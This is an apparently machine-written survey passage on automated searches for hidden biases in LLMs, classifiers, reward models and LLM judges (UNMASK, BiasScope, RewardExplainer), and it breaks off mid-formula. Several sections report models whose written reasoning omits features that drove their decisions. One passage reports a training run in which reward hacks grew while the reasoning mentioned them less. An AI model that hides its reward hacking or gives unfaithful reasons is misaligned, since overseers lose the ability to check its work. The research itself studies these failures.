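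To save money, the pipeline works in stages. It starts with about 200 inputs, adds more at each stage, and can stop early if a feature has clearly succeeded or clearly failed. Repeated checks give a feature with no effect several chances to look significant. The O'Brien–Fleming rule compensates by demanding much stronger evidence early on. When the pipeline has used a fraction t of the inputs, the p-value must be below

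α(t) = 2[1 − Φ(z* / √t)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z* is the value that z must reach once all inputs are in. With z* = 3.43, z must exceed 6.9 after a quarter of the inputs and 4.9 after half. A feature with no effect would pass the halfway check about once in 800,000 tries, so the early checks add almost nothing to the error that the final threshold allows.

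*Futility stopping* drops features that are unlikely to reach significance. Once a feature has caused at least 25 flips, the pipeline simulates the remaining inputs many times, assuming that the effect keeps its current size. If fewer than 1% of the simulations end in a significant result, it drops the feature. For example, it dropped an edit that listed an applicant's pronouns after the name, for which interview rates differed by only 1.6 points. Dropped features still count in the Bonferroni correction, so the threshold doesn't become easier for the others. Early stopping cut the total cost by about a third.

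The strict threshold hides many weak effects, so the number of biases found is a lower bound. With 1,600 pairs, of which 20% flip, and a threshold of 0.001, an effect has to be about 4.6 points for the test to detect it four times out of five. A weak effect passes mainly when chance has exaggerated it, so the smaller reported effects are probably somewhat too high. This contradicts the claim by Arcuschin and colleagues that the threshold makes their effect sizes lower bounds.

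About a third of the results have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, which is surprising after such a demanding test. The cause is probably the Agresti–Caffo method used for the intervals, which treats the two versions as if they came from separate groups of applicants and so ignores the pairing that McNemar's test depends on. For the religion effect, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while a paired calculation with the illustrative counts gives 2.3 to 5.2.

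### Findings for hiring, loans and admissions

All seven target models date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. The table lists the features that shifted the models' decisions and that the models cited in their reasoning in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. A range means that several versions of the edit gave significant results.

| Task | Favoured feature | Effect in percentage points |
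|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female candidate | Gemma 3 27B 5.0; Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.9; GPT-4.1 2.8–3.0; QwQ-32B 3.1–3.7; Claude Sonnet 4 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Name or affiliation associated with Black people | Gemma 3 12B 3.3; GPT-4.1 2.8–3.4; Grok 4.1 Fast 2.7–3.1; QwQ-32B 3.5–5.1; Claude Sonnet 4 3.0–3.7 |
| Hiring | Fluency in Spanish | QwQ-32B 4.0 |
| Loans | Female applicant | Gemma 3 12B 2.1; Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.7–2.8; GPT-4.1 1.5–1.7; Grok 4.1 Fast 2.1; QwQ-32B 2.2 |
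| Loans | Ethnic minority | QwQ-32B 2.0–2.2; Claude Sonnet 4 3.7–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 3.7 |
| Loans | Proficient English | Gemma 3 12B 3.5; Gemma 3 27B 4.8; Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.1 |
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B 3.3; Gemma 3 27B 4.4 |
| Admissions | Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.3; GPT-4.1 2.6–2.7; QwQ-32B 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minority | Gemma 3 12B 4.9–5.8; Gemma 3 27B 4.7–5.1; GPT-4.1 2.6–2.9; Claude Sonnet 4 4.6 |

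All 22 gender results favour women, and every result for race or ethnicity favours the minority. The 22 include repeats of the same feature, because o3 proposed it in several forms. In hiring alone, six forms of gender gave significant results. The edits included swapping pronouns, changing the first name, and putting "male" or "female" before a job title. Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for four of the eleven gender results in that task. Still, the same direction appears with different edits, in different tasks and in models from different companies, so an accident of wording is unlikely to explain it.

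The hiring results all come from one job description, for a software engineering role. Nobody has tested whether these models would also favour women for a nursing job. A model missing from a row of the table may still rely on that feature, since the effect may have been too small to detect or the model may have cited the feature too often in its reasoning to be listed.

Spanish, proficient English and formal tone are more interesting discoveries because earlier manual studies of these tasks had not covered them. In one pair, Gemma 3 12B rejected an application full of grammatical errors, citing the low credit score. It approved a version without the errors despite the same score, citing the small loan and the applicant's stable profession. These features didn't carry over consistently across tasks.

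They are also harder to interpret than a changed pronoun. The Spanish edit can add a line about translating documents, which is real work experience. However, a follow-up control suggested that part of the effect is ethnic or cultural, beyond speaking another language. In a pair that illustrates formal tone, the content changes too, since the formal applicant wants a holiday for the whole family and the casual one just wants to relax. A lender might also argue that careful writing is fair evidence of reliability.

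### Comparison with a manual study

The résumés came from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, who had decided in advance to study race and gender. In earlier studies, a simple instruction not to discriminate had largely removed both biases. Karvonen and Marks kept such instructions but made the task more realistic by adding a company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates.

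The automatic search found both biases, in the same direction as the manual study, without anyone listing them in advance. They were fairly easy to guess, though, because the prompt had pointed o3 towards protected attributes and the résumés had names and pronouns at the top. The effects were also smaller, roughly 3 to 5 points compared with 6 to 12 in the manual study. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the difference to the written reasoning, which Karvonen and Marks had found to reduce bias. The two studies also used different edits and partly different models, which may explain some of it.

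Karvonen and Marks also added a college affiliation to anonymised résumés, either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The college changed the models' decisions, but a college can signal prestige or region as well as race. To separate these explanations, they edited the open models' activations, which a black-box method can't do. At each layer, they averaged the activations over texts that signalled each race and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. While a model read a résumé, they moved its activations along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

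The direction came from a separate synthetic dataset that had nothing to do with colleges, yet the intervention significantly reduced the college effect. The effect therefore probably depended at least partly on the models' representation of race. Paired edits alone would have shown only that the college's name mattered.

### Why a model's stated reasons are not enough

The reasoning that a model writes before its decision can leave out features that affect the decision, so reading it can't reliably replace testing millions of edits, though it would take far less work. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always A. The models then became more likely to answer A on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

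Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions show the same gap for a feature that occurs naturally. The model rejected a janitor with an income of $156,564 when the application described him as Caucasian, saying that the income was implausible for a janitor and that it suspected fraud. It called the income strong and approved the loan when the application described him as African American. Neither explanation cites ethnicity. Random variation could have flipped the decision in this one pair, but the effect over 1,490 pairs was 6.0 points, and the reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flips.

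The 30% limit is less convincing for weaker effects, because many of the flips are random and the model has no reason to cite the feature in those. In the illustrative counts for religion, 224 flips followed the trend and 131 went against it. If the 131 were random, about as many of the 224 probably were too, so religion caused only about 93 flips, or 26% of all 355. A model could then cite religion every time it mattered, stay below 30% and still count as hiding it. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the flips, so it may have acknowledged almost half of the cases in which religion made the difference. This problem doesn't affect the ethnicity result, because the reported p-value implies that ethnicity caused more than half of the flips. In the pair that illustrates the Spanish effect, QwQ-32B even lists "bilingualism" among the candidate's strengths.

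Models also differ in how often they mention such features. Grok 4.1 Fast often guessed applicants' backgrounds from their names, and wrote that one applicant "adds diversity value". On unedited university applications, it cited one race feature in its reasoning 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Across the three tasks, 30 features counted as unverbalized biases in at least one of the other six models, but only three of these were also unverbalized biases in Grok. Grok mentioned another ten, and the remaining 17 had no significant effect on it.

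More open reasoning isn't necessarily more accurate. On loans, Grok described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The pipeline counts even a dismissal like this as citing the feature. If the feature did change the decision, the dismissal would be false, and arguably worse than not mentioning the feature, but the check would still remove the case from the results. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that Grok's remarks trigger their check too often, and write that Grok's underlying biases in admissions still exist. The evidence for those biases is thin, because the pipeline dropped 87% of the candidate features in admissions before giving Grok any edited inputs, so it never measured their effects.

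Training a model to reason at length may not close the gap. Arcuschin and colleagues report that Chua and Evans found reasoning models acknowledge an artificial hint, such as a professor's opinion of the right answer, in 59% of cases, against 7% for other models. To see whether this holds for natural features, Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, trained to reason through reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model. On loan decisions, the two models' reasoning mentioned 97.0% and 97.2% of the features with significant effects, and each model had three unverbalized biases. The percentages are weak evidence of candour, since many of these features are probably ordinary lending criteria that any loan officer would mention. The equal counts of unverbalized biases are more relevant, but they are small.

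A prompt can stop a model from mentioning a feature in its reasoning without removing the feature's effect on its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo judge political statements while posing as a radical Republican. This raised its rate of agreement by 32 percentage points, and 48% of the relevant reasoning mentioned the political identity. When they told it to hide the identity, the mentions disappeared, but agreement still rose by 39 points.

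Training can have a similar effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, for reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task as intended). Hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

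If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention its hacks less often.

A reward hack is a way of solving a task, not a feature of the input, but the same thing could happen with features. If a developer penalised every mention of an applicant's religion, the model might stop mentioning religion in its reasoning while its decisions still depended on it. Paired applications would still reveal this, because McNemar's test counts only the decisions.

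## Writing candidate shortcuts as rules a computer can run

When Arcuschin and colleagues search for biases, each candidate feature is a phrase such as "formal tone". That is enough to write an edit. But no program can use the phrase to count how many of MNLI's sentence pairs have the feature, and it takes another language model to judge whether an edit removed it. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava avoided both problems by having the proposer write each candidate as a line of Python code that is either true or false for a given input. In simplified form, one of their rules for MNLI is

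`len(hypothesis.split()) > 1.5 * len(premise.split())`

which is true if the hypothesis has more than one and a half times as many words as the premise.

UNMASK, a pipeline for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses the same rule at every stage. It runs the rule over the training data to see whether the feature predicts a label, then runs it on edited examples to check that the feature is gone, and finally uses it to sort the data into groups for retraining. A language model could detect the feature from a description instead, but less reliably. On ten simple test features, Qwen3-32B agreed with an exact program 93.9% of the time and Gemini Flash Lite 79.3%. On conditions that combine or negate two checks, Gemini Flash Lite's agreement fell to 58.2%.

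People have written such rules by hand for some time. *Errudite* (Wu et al., 2019) gave analysts a query language for grouping examples by their features, and automatic rewriting to test suspected causes of a model's errors. Language models can now write the rules too. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had them write features as Python functions for chess positions, images and texts, and a single chess predictor used up to 50,000 lines of this code. They wanted features that help to predict the right answer, such as the difference in value between the two players' pieces. Ravuru and Srivastava want only shortcuts, which are harder to verify.

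### From 625 proposals to ten rules

GPT-4o, the proposer, reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch, it suggests up to five surface patterns that a program can compute and that the task doesn't require. On MNLI it produced 625 candidates, the maximum under these settings.

Many of the candidates repeat each other, and merging those with nearly the same description left 395. Some of the code is wrong. For example, a rule meant to find the word "no" might search for the letters instead and so match "know". Qwen3-32B checks each description against the results of running its rule on the examples that inspired it, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty rules. After two rounds, 301 rules remained. A second merge combined rules that had similar descriptions and were true for largely the same examples, leaving 172.

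UNMASK then tests each rule for an association with each label on 70% of the examples, and retests those that pass on the other 30%. It discards a rule that is true for more than 90% of the examples with its label, because the rule may be part of the label's definition. It also discards a rule with a precision below 35%, meaning that fewer than 35% of the examples that satisfy the rule have the associated label. The rule that affected BERT most, that the sentences share more than two words, narrowly met both limits, as it is true for 88.5% of entailments and has a precision of 39%.

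Finally, UNMASK scores the remaining rules by strength of association, frequency and precision, removes closely related rules and keeps the top ten. Ravuru and Srivastava set the number ten in advance, so it doesn't measure how many shortcuts MNLI contains.

### Odds ratios and false discoveries

The rule with the strongest association is true if the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". Ravuru and Srivastava report percentages for it, which imply roughly these counts among the 1,500 held-out pairs:

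| | Contradiction | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rule true | 5 | 1 |
| Rule false | 495 | 999 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. When the rule is true, the odds of contradiction are 5/1 = 5. When it is false, they are 495/999, or about 0.5. The *odds ratio* divides the first by the second:

OR = (5 × 999) / (1 × 495) ≈ 10.1,

which is close to the reported 10.01. If the rule had no association with the label, the odds ratio would be 1.

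Fisher's exact test keeps the row and column totals fixed and calculates how often chance alone would produce a table at least this uneven. Here a third of all pairs are contradictions, and about 1.8% of the time chance would put five or more of them among the six pairs that satisfy the rule.

An odds ratio based on six pairs is very uncertain. If one of the five contradictions had another label, the ratio would fall to 4.0 and the p-value would rise to about 0.10. The estimate is probably also too high. *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* (Liu, 2026) reports that in simulations with samples of 100, a true odds ratio of 9.33 gave an average estimate of 11.15. Choosing rules partly for their high odds ratios adds to this error. The association is probably real, because the rule had already passed on the larger part of the data. A program could apply the rule to all of MNLI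 with almost no compute, which would give a much firmer estimate.

With 172 rules and three labels, UNMASK makes 516 tests. The Bonferroni correction would accept only p-values below about 0.0001. UNMASK instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false results among those it accepts. For this it uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

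p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/M,

and accepts the first k results. Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, give an example with ten p-values, of which the four smallest are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.006 and 0.03. With α = 0.05, Bonferroni requires every p-value to be at most 0.005 and accepts two of them. Benjamini–Hochberg allows the third to be as high as 0.015, so it accepts three. The fourth would have to be at most 0.020, and the larger ones miss their limits too. In UNMASK's tests, p-values up to 0.004 passed, about 40 times the Bonferroni limit.

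According to *Finding distributions that differ, with false discovery rate control*, the procedure is known to keep the false discovery rate below α if the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. UNMASK's tests may meet neither condition, because many rules overlap and a rule that makes one label more common must make another rarer. The 5% rate is therefore approximate, and the second test on held-out data provides extra protection.

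### Testing whether a model uses a rule

Everything so far concerns the dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava then tested BERT and RoBERTa, small classifiers from 2018 and 2019, because earlier work had established some of the shortcuts each uses.

A quick screening step first tests each rule on pairs where the rule is true but the correct label differs from the one associated with the rule, such as neutral pairs with "not" in the hypothesis. A model that relies on the rule should choose the associated label more often on these pairs than on pairs where the rule is false. All ten rules passed for both models, so only the later edits distinguished the rules from one another.

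For the edits, GPT-4o rewrites a pair to make the rule false while keeping the right label. A program runs the rule on the new text, and Qwen3-32B labels the pair without knowing what the label should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with a record of its earlier attempts. For each accepted edit, UNMASK computes the shift in the probability that the model gives to the rule's label:

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair).

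If BERT gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 before the edit and 0.80 after it, Δp is −0.10, or −10 percentage points. Unlike counting flipped decisions, this measure can detect effects too small to change the model's answer, as in this example, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. UNMASK concludes that a model uses a rule if the average shift is below −3 points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

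The table lists the ten rules by odds ratio. "Frequency" is the share of pairs with the associated label that satisfy the rule. The shifts are averages over three training runs of BERT.

| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Frequency | Shift in points | Edited pairs | Use shown in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |
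| Absolute word in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| "there", "was", "is" or "are" in premise; "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
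| "and", "but" or "however" in premise; "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
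| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | 421 | Both |

The odds ratio is a poor guide to how much a feature affects the model. The rule with the largest shift has an odds ratio of only 3.49, but it is true for most entailments. A common cue appears in many training examples, so a model has more opportunity to learn it than a rare one, even if the rare cue predicts the label better.

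BERT may use the top rule, although Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as one that neither model uses. The rule's average shift in BERT, −7.4 points, is larger than the shifts of two rules that they say BERT does use, but those rules had 78 and 75 edited pairs and this one had 27. By their own calculation, the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. With the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough for the rule to pass. There is better evidence that RoBERTa ignores at least one rule, the one with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, because 78 edits produced almost no average shift.

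Counting nine rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa also exaggerates the difference between the models. The ten rules express only three ideas: word overlap, negative or absolute words, and a long hypothesis. Both models use at least one rule of each kind, and they differ only on narrow variants of the negative or absolute words idea.

The descriptions don't always match the code, so it is worth reading both. UNMASK describes the third rule in the table as "contradictory absolute terms", but the code only checks whether exactly one of the sentences contains a word from a short list, not whether the sentences contradict each other. Such a mismatch is easy to find when a rule is written as code, whereas a phrase like "formal tone" has no exact definition to compare it with.

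A program that checks edits can also miss a negation that remains. In one example, the hypothesis begins "In Nepal, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form" and explains that "no one" knows the style. GPT-4o changed this to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". Any reader would still see a negation, but the negation rule is now false because its word list includes "can't" and omits "cannot". If "cannot" affects BERT as "no" does, edits like this one make BERT's reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

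### Retraining on the discovered groups

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. Pairing each identity with toxic or non-toxic gives 16 overlapping groups. With ordinary training, BERT classified 92.59% of all comments correctly, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, was only 58.97%.

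Seven of the ten rules that UNMASK selected concern identity or prejudice, and together they name six of the eight identities. The other three cover insults, interjections and frequent use of "you". Edits shifted both models' predictions for all ten rules. The largest shift, 67 points in BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a moderator would want a model to use them. UNMASK tests whether a rule predicts the label and whether the model uses it, but relies mostly on the proposer's judgement to decide whether the rule is a shortcut.

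The retraining method, deep feature reweighting, comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They found that a network trained in the ordinary way often learns the relevant features as well as the shortcuts, but its last layer gives the shortcuts too much weight. Their method trains a new last layer on data in which every group is equally common and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. This normally requires human labels for the groups, but UNMASK uses its rules instead. Each rule divides the comments into four groups, based on whether the rule is true of the comment and whether the comment is toxic.

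This raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%, while overall accuracy fell to 90.99%. With hand-labelled groups, Kirichenko and colleagues had raised it from 55.6% to 70.1%, a slightly larger gain from a weaker starting model. The results suggest that the rules can replace identity labels for retraining on this dataset, but they don't show that automatic groups are better.

A simpler search could rank single words by how much more common a label is when the word is present. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, scores words and word pairs in this way, multiplying

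log [P(label | word) / P(label)]

by the logarithm of how often the word and label occur together, so that very common words don't dominate. Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK with a similar word-based search, using the same retraining method for both.

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy, mean and standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 58.97 ± 1.32 |
| Ten highest-scoring words | 64.80 ± 6.91 |
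| Words that also pass UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.19 ± 0.85 |
| Language-model proposals without the tests | 65.10 ± 4.21 |
| All ten UNMASK rules | 70.67 ± 2.79 |
| Nine UNMASK rules that also pass a stricter edit test | 71.84 ± 1.94 |

The ten highest-scoring words were all insults, so none of them identified a group that the benchmark tracks. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the 3.65-point lead over the tested words to the richer rules that a language model can write. But the 71.84% result also benefits from a test with edits that the words didn't go through. It is fairer to compare the words with all ten rules, which lead by about 2.5 points, less than the rules' standard deviation. Statistical testing has a clearer benefit, since it improved the word-based search and made its results much more stable.

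The ranking reverses with another debiasing method, product of experts, in which a small model learns to predict toxicity from the features alone. The main model is trained in combination with the small one, so it gains little by learning what the features already explain. Worst-group accuracy was 65.96% with UNMASK's rules and 69.34% with single words. Compared with the average of the simpler searches, UNMASK did better in all eight groups of harmless comments that mention an identity and worse in all eight groups of toxic ones. The model trained with UNMASK's rules labeled fewer of these comments toxic, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more abuse. Average accuracy over the 16 groups was 77.64% with UNMASK, 78.07% with single words, and 77.67% without debiasing. Product of experts mainly moved errors from one group to another, and which result is better depends on how harmful each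 kind of error is.

On MNLI, product of experts worked better than retraining the last layer. A weighted version raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. Retraining the last layer lowered accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points, and accuracy in the worst group, formed by label and negation, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer can't correct patterns spread over three labels. But Kirichenko and colleagues had retrained only BERT's last layer on the same dataset, using hand-labelled groups from separate validation data, and raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%. So part of the problem may be UNMASK's groups or its reuse of examples BERT had already trained on.

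### Preference data without a target model

The statistical stages of UNMASK don't need a target model, so they can also search evaluation datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava ran them on RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for *reward models*, which score responses for use in training other models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six subsets, and most prompts have one right response and three wrong ones.

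Ravuru and Srivastava describe the results as known biases of reward models, but they obtained them without using a reward model, and several of the features probably come from how the benchmark was built. In the safety subset, apologetic language has an odds ratio of 25.5 for the right response, and refusing a request for personal information has one of 161. Malik and colleagues paired one response that declines the request with three that comply, so refusal wording marks the right answer by design. This is still a weakness in the benchmark, because a reward model that always preferred an apology would do well on this subset even if it couldn't tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

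In the subset on staying on topic, the odds ratio for being wrong is 6.39 for responses of more than 300 words and 6.11 for those with more than three bullet points. Malik and colleagues produced the wrong responses by having a language model alter the prompts, which may have made those responses longer. Other researchers have found that reward models prefer long answers, but a model with that preference would score lower on this subset, so the data can't be evidence that reward models have it.

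Other features look like ordinary content. Among questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the names of the Harry Potter houses have an odds ratio of 3.6 for a right response. A question asking for one of the houses would explain this better than noise in the labels, which is Ravuru and Srivastava's explanation. In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" has an odds ratio of 22.7. The phrase may be a habit of one model that happened to solve more of the problems.

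The subset on following precise instructions was the only one that produced no significant features, out of 95 candidates. Ravuru and Srivastava leave open whether it has no surface cues or only cues that their rules can't express. The first explanation is favoured by how Malik and colleagues built the subset. They took all four responses to each prompt from the same model, so that the responses would differ as little as possible except in whether they followed the instruction. But with only 160 prompts, the search could also have missed weaker cues.

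## Letting the target model's responses steer the search

A search can show the proposer how the target model behaves and use each test's results to choose the next test. UNMASK's search of RewardBench 2 did neither, since it involved no reward model. In the loan and hiring tests, the proposer wrote candidates without seeing any of the target model's decisions, which were used only to confirm or refute those candidates. Researchers have mostly tried searches guided by the target model's responses on LLM judges and reward models.

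The best argument for this design is that it can find features few people would think to list. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) studied Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. A proposer model reads several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and suggests attributes that are more common in the high-scoring answers. Other models then rewrite answers to add each attribute. An attribute looks promising if adding it raises the reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, prefers the version without it. The search then generates four variations of each of the most promising attributes and repeats the cycle.

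For questions about political opinions, one of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the proposer suggested spelling errors. Adding them lowered the average reward by 0.40, and a variation with doubled words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge almost never preferred the triple-spaced version. A search that kept only successful candidates would have dropped this line of variations before trying extra spaces.

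### Should the proposer see the target's outputs?

Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tested 320 candidates. Five rounds with four variations per candidate worked best, followed by three rounds with eight variations, then a single round. They ran each search only once, and only six of the 20 topics produced any results, so this is weak evidence that feedback helps.

A second experiment casts some doubt on how much the scores help at the start. Wang and colleagues planted a preference in a reward model by adding a fixed bonus to any answer with a certain feature, such as an opening "Sure", and then added random noise to the scores. The proposer still suggested the right feature when the noise was much larger than the bonus, so it was probably naming conspicuous differences between the answers regardless of their scores. It did best when answers with and without the feature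 were both fairly common, though each condition had only ten trials. Reading real answers therefore seems useful, because they contain features like typos that a proposer might not think of, but the scores may matter mainly in later rounds.

A search guided by the target's decisions can also pick up chance patterns in them, so its findings need to be checked on fresh data at the end. Wang and colleagues applied a stricter test to 17 candidates that had already passed a corrected test, using a final set of unseen prompts, and 10 held up for both the reward model and the judge.

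### How BiasScope turns a judge's errors into named biases

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, a paper from February, search for the biases of LLM judges by collecting their mistakes. CAL also starts from mistakes but selects them by comparing hidden states, whereas BiasScope needs only text. Each round has five steps:

1. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, takes pairs of responses from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. It rewrites the worse response in each pair to display a bias drawn at random from a library.
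2. The judge chooses between the two responses and gives its reasoning. BiasScope keeps the pairs where it chose the worse one.
3. The judge explains each wrong choice again, in more depth. The hope is that a model defending a mistake will reveal more of what misled it. This step raised the number of biases found from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another.
4. The teacher reads the pair and the explanations and decides whether a cognitive bias caused the error. If so, it names and defines the bias, and then merges it with any similar one.
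5. To validate a new bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. If the judge's error rate rises at all, the bias joins the library and the next round can use it.

The library starts with seven known biases, including biases towards long answers, cited authorities and answers labelled as revised. Within four rounds, the search validated 14 to 48 biases for each of seven open models. The edits raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 41.7% to 52.5%. The biases it found include preferences for novel ideas, formal language, answers that match a source word for word, and concrete instructions where caution would be wiser.

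Some of the discovered biases are descriptions of errors rather than features, and it's unclear what the teacher would add to a text to test them. "Algorithm misidentification bias" comes from a case where the judge mistook one way of finding prime numbers for another, and "numerical bias" is partly a tendency to get sums wrong.

The validation step is also very lenient. For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" (feeling entitled to behave badly after behaving well) passed because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. The error rate on the unedited pairs varied by more than that from one round to the next. The rise to 46.8% for "elaboration bias" is much more convincing evidence that the edits had an effect.

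But even a large rise may not come from the named bias. The rewriting prompt asks for clear, logical and persuasive text, so a wrong answer polished by a 72-billion-parameter model might mislead a small judge whichever bias the prompt names. A control that rewrote the answers without naming any bias would measure this effect. Two results give some reason to suspect it. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the list of biases includes preferences for both complex and simple explanations. Stronger teachers also found more biases and caused more errors. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that the biases are genuine, but one would expect the same result if stronger teachers wrote more persuasive wrong answers.

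Length is another possible cause. In a test on RewardBench, the rewritten responses were about 30% longer than the originals and raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues truncated them to roughly the original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding rates were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. They stress that some effect remained after truncation, whereas responses edited only for length caused fewer errors than the originals once truncated. Truncation removed about nine tenths of the increase in errors, but this probably overstates the role of length, since a response that breaks off also looks worse.

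### A harder test set for judges

Lai and colleagues used ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B to build JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten edited versions of each JudgeBench pair, 6,200 in all, and kept the 1,341 on which Qwen3-32B chose wrongly in both orders. Four trained annotators then checked the answers, with help from strong models on ambiguous cases, and removed 163 pairs whose two answers were equivalent.

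| Judge | Error on JudgeBench (%) | Error on JudgeBench-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4 | 67.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4 | 47.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9 | 20.4 |

Three of the five judges, all strong models from 2024 and 2025 that have since been superseded, did worse than guessing. This suggests that edits based on a tiny model's biases can mislead much larger ones. However, the figures don't measure how often such edits succeed, because Lai and colleagues kept only the 22% of edited pairs that had fooled another model, Qwen3-32B. That model would have got some of these pairs wrong without any edit, so the selection also favours questions that were already hard. Testing the judges on the unedited versions of the same 1,178 pairs would separate the effect of the edits from the difficulty of the original questions.

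### Training an explainer on changes in reward

BiasScope's teacher doesn't get better at naming biases from one round to the next. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) uses test results to train the proposer itself. This proposer, the explainer, is a small language model that reads a prompt and two responses and states what made a reward model score one of them higher. He, Wu and colleagues call each such statement a mechanism.

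The explainer first learns the format from 4,825 examples written by GPT-4o. It then proposes mechanisms for 4,000 new pairs, and GPT-5.4-mini tests each mechanism m with two counterfactual edits. One adds m to the lower-scoring response y_L, and the other removes it from the higher-scoring response y_H. The mechanism passes if

r(y_L with m) > r(y_L) and r(y_H without m) < r(y_H),

where r is the score from the reward model. For each pair, the mechanisms that pass form a set M⁺, and an equal number that fail form a set M⁻. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on such comparisons, then minimises

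−log σ(β [log π(M⁺)/π₀(M⁺) − log π(M⁻)/π₀(M⁻)]),

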